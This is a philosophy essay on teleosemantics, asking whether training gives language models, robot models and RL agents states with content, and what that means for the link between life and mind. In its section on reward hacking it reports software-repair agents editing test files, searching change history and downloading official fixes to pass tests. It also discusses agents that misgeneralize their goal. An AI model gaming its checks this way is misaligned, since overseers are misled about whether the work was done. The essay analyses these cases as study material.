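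Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, and that their accuracy depends on the actual state of the game. This is a reasonable conclusion about a state that helps the model predict moves because it matches the position. But a program generated most of the 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. The model tracks an abstract position determined by the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could represent physical things such as cities or coconuts.

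It is also uncertain how much of the board the model represents. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello model to produce whole boards. These boards often contained mistakes, but even a wrong board could have exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. We would expect this if the original training favored information that distinguishes one set of legal moves from another and did not reward getting the rest of the board right.

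### What researchers find in larger models

Ordinary text lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of games, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce such states only in limited areas. There is some evidence that it does produce them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations, and that events fell in chronological order along certain directions. Goldstein and Levinstein consider probe results strong evidence that language models carry information about the world, which is one of the conditions for representation in leading theories.

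More recent work looks for signs of truth in general. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) examined value vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that a layer adds to the model's activity in varying amounts. The researchers ranked them by how well their use predicted the right answers to multiple-choice questions, testing each on at least 1,000 questions. A small number did far better than chance. This is evidence that something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the vectors were selected for making that distinction. Also, because people wrote the questions and answers, a vector that tracked what people accept would have scored just as well.

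Training on pictures raises the same question about selection. The network CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its internal states functions that involve the world, because its success in training depends only on matching the pairs correctly. On their view, a model trained only on text could represent dogs while one trained on millions of pictures of dogs did not.

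### Does pre-training ever register a falsehood?

Williams argues that pre-training has the wrong standard of success for content about the world. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong. It would also have made a good prediction, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Pre-training corrects a model only for being improbable, so it would not correct a false continuation that is also the likeliest one.

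This seems correct about ordinary pre-training, though engineers can change the procedure. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes a method that applies direct preference optimization during pre-training. The method treats correct answers as preferred and false answers sampled from the model as rejected, so it penalizes some falsehoods. Williams's argument is therefore about next-token prediction and may not apply to other training done during pre-training.

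*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. Williams doesn't go this far, because a model could track facts as a step toward predicting words. Suppose it has to continue a story in which a character who is bad at geography names a country's capital. It might first work out the real capital, then use it to choose a plausible mistake. Its overall task would concern text, but one of the states it used would concern the capital. Similarly, the frog succeeds overall by getting fed, but some cells in its visual system detect edges.

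Williams describes how to test whether models work this way. The test requires cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Sydney" probably occurs with "Australia" more often than the capital, "Canberra", does, and "Lagos" with "Nigeria" more often than the capital, "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations among them more closely match the actual relations between countries and capitals, and separately adjust them to more closely match the word statistics. If the model relies on the facts, the first change should improve its predictions more than the second.

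Jack Merullo and colleagues found that language models answer some questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. Adding the same vector while a model was processing other countries tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The relation between country and capital therefore affects the model's processing, but it could still be a relation between words rather than places.

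In the other experiment, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in two pre-trained models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models worse at naming its country. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, but pre-training had selected the models for giving probable answers. The researchers also didn't try the rival change of disturbing the pattern of words by a similar amount. The result suggests that the models use something like a map, but the map could be of how people write about places rather than of the places themselves.

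### Questions that raters get wrong

Fine-tuning adds a standard besides probability, but that standard may not be truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning redirects a model's states toward human beliefs. Cojocariu likewise argues that a model gets its connection to the world from its raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry as a direct result. A rater, by contrast, compares a model's answer with what the rater already believes, and only the resulting preference affects the model. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that a model has access to truths only through the people who write and rate text, who can easily distort those truths.

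A standard of success set by others doesn't in itself rule out meaningful content. Basset Hounds got theirs from breeders, who judged the dogs by how well they tracked game. But raters' mistakes can change which answers count as successful. Suppose nearly all raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia. "Sydney" is then y⁺ in the formula and "Canberra" is y⁻, and the loss falls as the model gives "Sydney" a higher probability. The internal state responsible for this is false if it represents which city is the capital, but true if it represents which city the raters think is the capital.

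The formula has no term for truth. Changing the raters' beliefs about Australia's capital would change the updates, but changing only the capital itself would not. True answers do well only because raters usually believe what is true. On Shea's theory, this favors the view that the state represents the raters' beliefs, because its match with those beliefs explains its success more directly than its match with the facts. The theories of Millikan and Papineau seem to give the same result if success means keeping a place in the model, because a state keeps its place by agreeing with the raters.

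Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges in their example mean to reward accuracy, so a judge who picks "Sydney" is mistaken by their own standard. That is true, and it gives the model a purpose that its states can fail to serve. But this purpose comes from people's intentions, as a voltmeter's does. If a state is about Australia's capital only because the judges intended to reward true answers about it, its content looks derived.

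A better answer is that tracking the facts may be the most efficient way for a model to win raters' approval. The model has no direct access to what each rater believes, and different raters make different mistakes. If one rater thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, another thinks it is Melbourne and most know it is Canberra, the model does best overall by answering "Canberra". The same is true of thousands of other questions. A false answer would do better only where most raters share the mistake, and the model could handle those cases by working out the fact and then adjusting its answer, as in the story about the character who is bad at geography. If the model does track the facts in this way, training has selected some of its states for carrying information about the world, even though the reward was for agreeing with people.

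A version of Williams's test could check this. Researchers could train a model with raters who share a known set of false beliefs, then examine its internal states when it gives a false answer. They might find a state that still correctly distinguishes Canberra from Sydney and a later step that overrides it, in which case blocking that step should restore the true answer. Or they might find only states that lead straight to "Sydney", which would favor the view that the model tracks the raters' beliefs. The results could vary by topic.

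Raters also reward answers for reasons other than believing them. Mitchell, one of the researchers who developed direct preference optimization, writes in a dissertation that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one, which trains models to favor rhetoric over truth. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that preference training can turn harmless uncertainty about factual questions into confident errors. In such cases, something like "what a rater will find convincing" might describe what training selected for more accurately than "true" or "what raters believe". Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that the contents of a model's states may be "alien" and match no human concept, because such unusual pressures produced them.

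Removing the human raters doesn't necessarily help. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two ways to choose the preferred answer automatically. One checks each answer against reference texts, so the standard is what people wrote in those texts. The other uses the model's own confidence as a stand-in for truth, so it can reward a mistake the model was already confident in.

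Raters could instead wait to see what happens. Suppose someone asks on Monday whether it will rain in Canberra on Tuesday, and a rater judges the model's answers on Wednesday by checking a rain gauge. The rater would no longer approve an answer because it matched a false belief about Tuesday's weather, however many people held that belief on Monday. The gauge might be faulty, and we could ask whether the model's state is about rain or about gauge readings, but that is the familiar problem of distal content.

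## Systems trained on the results of their actions

A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, whereas a language model learns mostly from text and from people's opinions of its answers. But some artificial systems learn from the results of their actions. When a robot folds a shirt or a model writes a program that passes a test, training strengthens whatever led to that result. It should be easier to argue that such a system has world-involving functions, since its success depends on the shirt or the program. Any camera or body the system has is only part of the reason.

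### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP processes pictures, but it isn't trained on the results of its actions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, CLIP turns 32,768 images and their texts into vectors. Training makes the vectors more similar for the real pairs and less similar for the more than one billion wrong pairings.

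If people often post pictures of wolves captioned "my husky", training rewards CLIP for matching wolves with "husky", because the loss depends on which text came with which picture, not on whether the text is true.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's selectionist view, a camera gives a system a more direct causal link to the world but doesn't change what makes a state persist. Engineers build many models that accept images by adding a small network to a trained language model, whose weights they leave unchanged. The added network converts images into vectors the language model can use. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that such a system has whatever content its language model already had, and that the added network contributes none.

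They may be too strict about CLIP. They argue that predicting text favors states that track hidden causes. A dog is a hidden cause of both a photograph of it and the caption "dog", so their argument seems to apply to CLIP too, with the same gap.

### A language model attached to a robot

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, which connects a language model to a robot in a kitchen. The robot has a list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. To choose one, the system multiplies two numbers:

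- the probability, according to the language model, that the skill is a useful next step in carrying out the instruction
- the probability, according to a separate network called a value function, that the skill would succeed in the current situation

Suppose you ask the robot for an apple and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3, while the value function gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple.

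Reinforcement learning produced the value function. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if two out of three people who watched a video of it judged it a success, and 0 otherwise. The language model received no such training, so its weights did not change when the robot succeeded or failed. On the selectionist view, the robot's body therefore gives the language model's states no new functions.

Ahn and colleagues say that the value functions ground the language model in the world. This is true in the sense that the functions keep the robot from attempting steps that are currently impossible, and they nearly doubled its performance. But the value functions are better candidates than the language model for having states about apples, since their training depended on what happened when the robot reached for things.

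### Copying a person or completing the task

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current interest in these models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Training for robot control changes the same network that processes the instruction. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gives some of the network's states new functions, because those states help the robot handle objects successfully.

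That argument requires training that depends on success, but many of these models learn only by imitation. A person operates the robot, and training rewards the network for reproducing the person's movements, including any mistakes. The standard is agreement with people, as it is in preference training. Success has an indirect influence, because people usually succeed at the tasks they demonstrate, but the results of the robot's own actions don't affect the network's weights.

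Imitation also has a practical weakness, which the company Physical Intelligence explains in *π\*0.6* (2025). A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in a paper that shares this title, describe how they trained the company's model on its own attempts as well:

1. The robot attempts a task, such as folding a shirt, and people label the result a success or a failure. Every step before the last earns −1. The last earns 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure.
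2. A value function, V, learns to predict the total reward still to come.
3. Each action gets an **advantage**, which is the reward earned over the next several steps, plus V after those steps, minus V before them.
4. The model trains on good and bad actions alike, each with a label that tells it whether the advantage was high enough to count as positive. When the robot is in use, the label is always "positive".

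Suppose V predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, and after ten steps it predicts 80. Ignoring the researchers' rescaling, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and V now predicted 120 steps, the advantage would be −30. This method can also trace a failure to an earlier mistake. For example, a robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine may have grasped the holder at a bad angle much earlier.

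Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour on espresso making and on the most varied laundry task, and roughly halved failures. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up, from a starting position that often led to failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

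People still judged the results, but they judged an actual shirt, whereas raters assessing a claim about Australia's capital rely on what they believe. If the robot leaves a sleeve sticking out, the label changes, even if everyone expected the robot to succeed. So the states that guide the folding plausibly have functions that involve shirts. It is still unclear whether they are about folded shirts or shirts that look folded, since a hidden crease wouldn't change the label.

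But reward doesn't always come from the result of an action. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes a robot model trained with feedback from a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen. The robot model's average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4 percent to 75.1 percent. But if the world model's predictions were systematically wrong, training could reward the robot model for matching them. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use another network to help set the standard for success. When a robot puts the wrong object in a bowl, their method relabels the attempt as a success at putting that object in the bowl. A real robot's success rate rose from 0 to 56 percent in 160 attempts. The object did end up in the bowl, but a network assigned that task only after the attempt.

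### Programs that have to pass tests

A language model can also learn from the results of its actions, even though it has no body. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *TritonRL* (2025) explains, a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or by running code the model wrote. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version for code, in which the reward is 1 if the code passes all its tests within three seconds and 0 otherwise.

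A model might be trained to write a program that gives the number of days in any month. The reward depends on what the program does when it runs, so a program that crashes will fail even if a rater likes it. This gives the model's states a standard outside the text it processes. But the test doesn't connect the model to the calendar. If the test's author mistakenly believes that 1900 was a leap year, training will reward programs that give February 1900 an extra day.

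A test also covers only some cases. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes tests for a model that has to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of those programs contain an "assert" command, which should stop them if a given condition is false. If every program in the test were supposed to run to the end, an interpreter that ignored "assert" would pass. The tests therefore include programs that have to stop with an error.

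### Functions and goals

In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Patrick Butlin argues that all these kinds of training can give parts of a system selected-effect functions, but only some give the whole system a goal. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and some pattern of activity in it may have the function of getting pandas labeled correctly. But AlexNet as a whole has no goal, because during training it was given the right label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next.

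In reinforcement learning, a system's action affects the situation it faces next, and the feedback is a reward rather than the right answer. The system can therefore learn an action because it makes a later reward possible, even if the action brings no immediate reward. For example, a robot can learn to grip the coffee holder carefully. Butlin holds that a system has goals, and is an agent, if it learned to produce its outputs for the sake of such later results.

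According to Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. An agent is still an agent after its training ends and engineers fix its weights. But if engineers train a second network to copy the agent's choices, the copy isn't an agent, even if it always makes the same choices. A robot model trained only to imitate people would therefore have no goals, although the people it imitates do. Butlin also argues that a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, because its predictions during training don't affect the input it gets next. Training a language model to write code that passes tests seems different, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input and the reward comes only when the program is finished.

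Content doesn't require goals. On teleosemantic theories, the signals in a frog's visual system represent something even though the system has no goals of its own.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, the coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

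*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its way.

Langosco and colleagues also let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agents kept running right all 114 times they reached the wall. The value function used in training gave the highest values to positions near the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The errors became much rarer when 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

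On Millikan's or Papineau's approach, the function of running right is to get the coin, which is also what the designers wanted. Running to the right end and reaching the coin always went together in training, but only touching the coin earned a reward, so training would not have favored running right if there had been no coin. When the agent runs past the coin, it fails to perform this function because a Normal condition, a coin at the right-hand end, is missing. Nothing in the agent is broken, just as nothing is broken in a bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death. On Neander's theory, the agent's states are about whatever features of the screen they were selected for responding to, such as the wall, and they may be entirely accurate.

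Langosco and colleagues instead describe the agent as pursuing the wrong goal. Their definition is based on the agent's behavior in the new levels, specifically whether its path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward than as a fixed routine, and whether it earns little of the reward it was trained on. Butlin's account is based on what the training promoted, so it seems to imply that the agent's goal is still to get coins. Langosco and colleagues' definition is better for predicting where the agent will run. But someone who saw only the new levels and knew nothing about the training would have no reason to think the agent had missed anything.

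### Changing the tests instead of the program

The CoinRun agent scores badly when the coin moves. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system scores well without doing the intended task. *LEGO-RL* (2026) documents several examples from the training of agents that repair software. Some agents edited the test files, at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent. Others looked through the software's change history, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent, and a few downloaded the official repair. These rates were measured before defenses were added.

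Suppose an agent edits a test so that it always passes, and the resulting reward strengthens the pattern of weights responsible. On Garson's theory, if that pattern outlasts its competitors because of that reward, it acquires the direct function of getting tests to pass by changing them. The next time it does so, it is performing its function rather than malfunctioning, even though that function conflicts with the one the designers intended. Cocaine addiction is a similar case.

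A defender of derived functions could say instead that engineers train agents to repair software, so the pattern has the derived function of repairing software and fails to perform it. Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different kinds of function. The direct function is more useful for predicting what the agent will do, and the derived function explains why the agent's designers call the result a failure.

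The rates don't show how many of these shortcuts had acquired such a function. An agent may first edit a test because of something it learned in pre-training, and the editing has no function of this kind until a reward has strengthened it. A reward isn't always enough, either. In 2.5 percent of cases, the grading program itself applied the correct repair, so an agent could earn the reward whatever it had done. Training might then strengthen a habit that hadn't helped to pass any tests, and that habit wouldn't acquire the function of passing them.

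The defenses included hiding the tests until grading and undoing any changes to them. Once editing a test earns no reward, training no longer reinforces it, and on a modern-history theory the behavior would eventually lose its function.

When training does reward editing a test, the result is a fairly clear case of a world-involving function. To change the test, an agent has to find the right file, and it succeeds only if the file is there and the grader uses it. A state selected for guiding this search could represent where the file is, and it would be false if the file had moved. But the state would be about the test, whereas the designers wanted an agent that tracked the fault in the software.

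## What follows for the continuity of life and mind

If training can give a robot's internal states content about shirts, then some things that represent the world aren't alive. This bears on an old question about how mind relates to life. As *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* recounts, Aristotle treated life as a sort of bridge between the physical and the mental. Descartes took living bodies to be machines, which left him to explain how mind relates to matter. Later writers such as Herbert Spencer and John Dewey again held that mind is continuous with life. Teleosemantics seems to support their view, since it explains thoughts in terms of functions like those of hearts and glands, but it supports only some of the things "continuity" can mean.

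### Three claims about life and mind

*Life-mind continuity* (Oest 2024) quotes in full two claims that Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished in a 1994 essay on Spencer and Dewey, which he called weak and strong. The weak claim is that anything with a mind is alive, though some living things have no mind. The strong claim is that mind is "literally life-like" in that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organization, which is richer in mind.

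"Weak continuity" is also a natural name for something more modest, the idea that minds evolved gradually. The terms below keep the claims apart:

- **Weak continuity** is the claim that minds developed by degrees from functional capacities of living things. It leaves open whether something that isn't alive could have a mind.
- **Strong continuity** is the claim that life and mind share one basic organization, so that mind is an enriched form of life.
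- **The life requirement** is the claim that only living things can have minds. This is what Godfrey-Smith called weak continuity.

Some versions of strong continuity imply the life requirement, but people also defend versions that don't. Godfrey-Smith reasoned that if mind's organization includes life's, anything that thinks "must have a lot of what it takes to be alive". Oest replies that something can have a lot of what it takes without having all of it. A machine might share the organization that life and mind have in common but lack something else that life requires, such as a metabolism. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he had meant a version that does imply the life requirement.

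Evan Thompson's version, in *Mind in Life* (2007), adds that "life is mind-like". According to Wheeler's *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011), Thompson thinks that earlier versions neglected experience and that some concepts we need for understanding human experience apply to all living things. For example, an organism constantly replaces its matter, so it isn't tied to any particular matter, but it always needs more. Thompson sees this "needful freedom" as a simple counterpart of the way people look beyond their present situation.

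Thompson also holds that every living thing has at least minimal cognition. Wheeler points out that evolution would then have enriched something already mental, whereas we would expect an account of continuity to explain how mind arose from something non-mental. He thinks Thompson's view hides that problem more than it solves it.

### An argument for the life requirement

Teleosemantics may seem to imply the life requirement because of the following argument, which concerns original content:

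1. Content requires functions.
2. Functions require selection.
3. Only living things undergo selection.
4. Therefore, only living things have states with content.

If having a mind requires having states with content, it follows that only living things can have minds.

Every teleosemantic theory accepts premise 1. Papineau puts it in biological terms, describing representations as states whose "biological function" is to guide behavior in ways that suit certain conditions. But we could drop the word "biological" and still use his rule to find a state's content, because it requires a state to have the function of guiding behavior, wherever that function came from.

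Defenders of organizational functions reject premise 2. But they hold that functions require a system that maintains itself, as living things do, so their theories lead toward the life requirement without relying on selection.

Neither of the first two premises mentions life, so the biological conclusion depends on premise 3. Taken literally, that premise is false on many teleosemantic theories. Millikan holds that words have histories of selection, and words aren't alive. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, count trial-and-error learning and cultural evolution among the processes that can give things functions. Living things carry out both, but the definition of a function doesn't require this.

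A weaker claim is that selection always involves living things somehow, since people repeat words and engineers set up the training of networks. This is more plausible, although clay crystals may undergo selection without any living thing involved. But it implies only that content depends on life somewhere in its history. Words and trained networks can both meet that condition without being alive.

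Another way to save premise 3 is to count only natural selection among organisms as selection. Premise 2 then becomes the much stronger claim that all functions come from natural selection, either directly or through mechanisms that natural selection produced. Some philosophers think that learned functions come from evolved learning mechanisms. But they need to explain why no other kind of selection could create functions by itself. They can't just say that other kinds may occur outside living things, because whether that matters is what's in dispute.

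A teleosemanticist who counts training as selection must therefore reject premise 3, and with it this argument for the life requirement. If a robot's training gave one of its states the function of tracking shirts, something that isn't alive has a state with content. The life requirement could still be true, since the robot may not have a mind.

### Gradual development

Teleosemantics fits weak continuity well because it lets us arrange living things in a series with no sudden jump from function to thought. A pineal gland has a function but represents nothing. A bacterium's magnetosome guides its swimming, and a frog's visual signal guides its tongue toward prey that may be in many different directions. A rat can acquire new signals during its life, and people can combine concepts into thoughts nobody has had before. At each stage, something can succeed or fail at doing what selection favored,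 and we don't need to identify the first creature with a mind.

Godfrey-Smith's 1996 book chapter *Naturalism and teleology* describes the function of cognition as helping an agent deal with a complex environment. This suggests a reason for the series. A creature that hunts flies needs signals about where food is, but one that lives on top of unlimited food has little use for them.

The case for weak continuity is still incomplete, since nobody has shown in detail how creatures came to think about democracy. Weak continuity also allows for large differences between creatures' abilities, because a series of small changes can lead to something very unlike what came before. Oest distinguishes continuity in how capacities developed from continuity among the capacities themselves.

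Teleosemantics doesn't imply strong continuity, because strong continuity concerns how a system is organized and teleosemantics concerns how it came to be that way. Swampman's body maintains itself just as Davidson's did, so it has whatever organization life and mind share. If that organization, suitably enriched, is all there is to a mind, then Swampman has a mind as soon as it exists, but on a historical theory of content it has no thoughts. Conversely, a trained network might have the right history but not an organism's way of maintaining itself.

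It is possible to accept both views, and Wheeler sketches a version of strong continuity that makes use of representation. He starts from the idea that genes code for traits. Genes don't determine every trait by themselves. Mississippi alligators, for example, lay their eggs in nests of rotting plants, and the temperature of the nest affects whether the young are male or female. But a computer program also produces its results only with the help of a working operating system, and we still say that it contains instructions. Wheeler suggests that genes count as coding for something because of two features of the way cells make proteins:

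- The code is arbitrary, in that a different sequence could have stood for the same building block of a protein.
- A separate mechanism in the cell reads the code and uses it.

Brain states that guide action may have both features too, and they also rely on outside help. For example, a driver going to San Jose can follow a remembered map or just the road signs. Wheeler writes that "life is in mind, but mind is not in life." If he is right, living things and minds share a basic organization, but genes don't have minds.

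Whether cells and brains share this organization is a question for biology and neuroscience, not teleosemantics. Even if they do, that wouldn't support the claim that meaningful content requires life, because computers also use arbitrary codes and have separate mechanisms that read them.

### Hutto and Myin's objection

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection explains how animals respond to the world but deny that it gives the animals' states content. They are enactivists, who think of cognition mainly as a living thing's active engagement with its surroundings. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they say the frog's signal has a target, which the frog can miss, and they call this simple directedness "Ur-intentionality". But they deny that the signal is true or false, because "biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy".

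Hutto and Myin give two main reasons. One is that we can fully explain what the frog does by its sensitivity to certain things and the history that produced it, so content adds nothing to the explanation. The other is that truth involves a special kind of standard, like the one people accept when they make claims to one another. They therefore think content arose with social practices. They call the problem of explaining content without such practices the Hard Problem of Content, and think correlation, matching structure and biological function can't solve it.

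Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, used songbirds to question the first reason. A young bird listens to an adult's song, may then go months without singing, and finally practices until its own song matches. If the bird is deaf by the time it practices, it never learns the song. Thomson argued that the bird's brain must store a representation of the adult's song and compare its own attempts with it. Myin replied that hearing the adult changes the bird's brain in a way that later affects how the bird learns, so we don't need to suppose that the brain stores information.

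Myin's reply describes the causes correctly but seems to leave something out. The bird corrects the notes that differ from a song it can no longer hear. To explain why it changes those notes and keeps others, we have to mention what the adult's song was like, and it is natural to say that the bird's memory of it can be more or less accurate. Myin could say that the memory merely has the function of producing a matching song, but then it is unclear what an accurate memory would have that this one lacks.

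Mann and Pain answer the second reason with Millikan's mapping rules. Smoke only correlates with fire, but a bee's dance is supposed to match the nectar's location, so a dance that doesn't match it is false. Mann and Pain take this to be all that a truth condition requires. Whether the dance matches also explains what we expect truth to explain, namely why bees succeed when they follow a true dance and usually fail when they follow a false one.

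John Haugeland doubted that biology could provide a strong enough standard of correctness, because he thought a whole species couldn't be wrong by a biological standard. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most poisonous butterflies in the area are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. Since every normal bird reacts this way, Haugeland held that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow.

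Mann and Pain reply that functions might also supply the further standard Haugeland wanted. Millikan's theory suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding a butterfly helps the birds only if it is poisonous, so the signal that makes them avoid it means "poisonous". That signal is false of an edible striped butterfly, even though every bird in the species makes the same mistake. Haugeland may still be right that the birds aren't wrong about color.

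Hutto and Myin also expect content to include how a thinker conceives of something. Mann and Pain discuss Fred, who is only mildly interested when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when he then hears that his neighbor Sam Clemens has died. Fred doesn't know that they were the same man. It may seem that his two beliefs must differ in content, and a history of selection might not explain the difference. Mann and Pain reply that Fred has two concepts of one man. His beliefs have the same truth condition, but they affect him differently because only one uses the concept he connects with his neighbor.

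This reply works for theories meant to explain only what a representation refers to. It also leaves the two sides less to disagree about. They agree on how the frog's eye and tongue evolved and on what makes a snap succeed, so Mann and Pain worry that the dispute is only about whether to use the word "true". *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a review of an earlier book by Hutto and Myin, compares their view with Stephen Stich's theory from the early 1980s, which also made no use of meanings. The reviewer finds Stich's doubts somewhat easier to justify, because Stich wrote before teleosemantics.

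The dispute matters for the argument about life because Hutto and Myin believe that simple animals have minds without content. They would therefore reject the step from "only living things have content" to "only living things have minds". They accept that human minds evolved gradually from simpler ones, but think that content appeared only when people developed certain practices. Critics object that this makes human thought too different from animal cognition. But an ability can be new in kind even if it developed by small steps, so the view is compatible with weak continuity.

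### Does something have to be at stake?

Other enactivists look for the standard in the organism itself. A bacterium swims toward glucose, which is food for it because of how its metabolism works. It has to keep producing and repairing itself or fall apart, so some conditions are better for it than others. It also adjusts its behavior to improve its situation. Thompson calls this activity sense-making and identifies it with cognition.

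On this view, a trained network has no standard of its own. If the network that sorts photographs of moles makes a mistake, a patient may suffer and the hospital may replace the network, but the network isn't trying to preserve itself. When we call its answer wrong, we judge it by what we want. Many people share the intuition behind this view, and it gives a reason to doubt that training creates real norms, even if training is a kind of selection.

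Thompson also thinks that appeals to selection overlook how organisms produce and maintain themselves. Replying to Daniel Dennett in *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), he objects for this reason to treating organisms as natural artifacts. He adds that natural selection is the fact that some inherited variations last and others don't, rather than an outside force that shapes organisms. A teleosemanticist can accept this account, since a trait can still last or spread because of what it does. Leaving out self-maintenance is a mistake only if content requires it.

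A defender of teleosemantics can point out that a history of selection is as independent of our wishes as a metabolism is. Some functions also work against the survival of the individual performing them. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but its sting has done what it was supposed to do. Enactivists could answer that the colony's survival is at stake, since Thompson counts insect colonies among the systems that maintain their own organization.

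Survival also doesn't determine what a state represents. A bar magnet can lead a bacterium to its death, but the death doesn't settle whether the bacterium's magnetosome misrepresented anything. Even if content requires something to be at stake for the organism, we still need a rule like Millikan's or Neander's to determine what the content is.

Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, raise a different problem for enactivists, who say that an organism evaluates its own condition and acts accordingly. If the evaluation has to be meaningful, it seems to need a further evaluation to give it meaning, and so on without end. But if a blind mechanism can do the evaluating, it is unclear what sense-making adds. Teleosemantics can accept a blind mechanism, because the mechanism's history is supposed to determine what counts as right or wrong.

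The demand that something be at stake for a system may not support the requirement that it be alive. As Wheeler reads Thompson's considered view, a system can have cognition if it maintains its own organization and adapts its behavior, even if it doesn't build its own physical boundary as a cell does. A robot could in principle meet these conditions without being alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, would also require physical self-production, so that the robot's norms aren't merely ones we attribute to it. Wheeler doesn't see what a physical boundary would add once a system already maintains itself.

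If Wheeler is right, this demand excludes the mole network but not every possible machine. Dennett's imagined robot, which has to look after itself for centuries, comes much closer to meeting it. A robot that also repaired itself and made its own parts would come closer still, and it might then be hard to say whether it was alive.

### From content to a mind

Content isn't enough for a mind. On Millikan's theory, a bee's dance is true or false, but nobody thinks the dance has a mind, and a single signal in a frog's visual system doesn't have one either. A mind presumably needs many states that work together, and perhaps goals, reasoning or experience as well.

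Even those who think mind is close to life disagree about what else mind requires. According to Oest, Thompson once took the sense-making of a bacterium to be a minimal form of mind, while Tom Froese and Di Paolo hold that cognition requires a nervous system. Fred Keijzer would rather separate cognition from mind, because talking about minds raises questions about free will, responsibility and rationality that cognitive science doesn't have to answer.

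Some of these further conditions might bring back the life requirement. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* argues that even someone who defines mental states by their functional roles can reject the usual view that many different materials could fill those roles. Either argument could be a reason to deny that a trained network has a mind, whether or not training is selection.

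Someone could consistently hold that a robot's states represent shirts and that only living things have minds. Dretske's Representational Thesis makes this combination harder to defend, because it doesn't treat being alive as a separate requirement for having a mind. On this thesis, a machine whose training gave it all the right functions would have a mind and experiences. Someone who finds that incredible can reject Dretske's view of the mind while keeping a teleosemantic theory of content.
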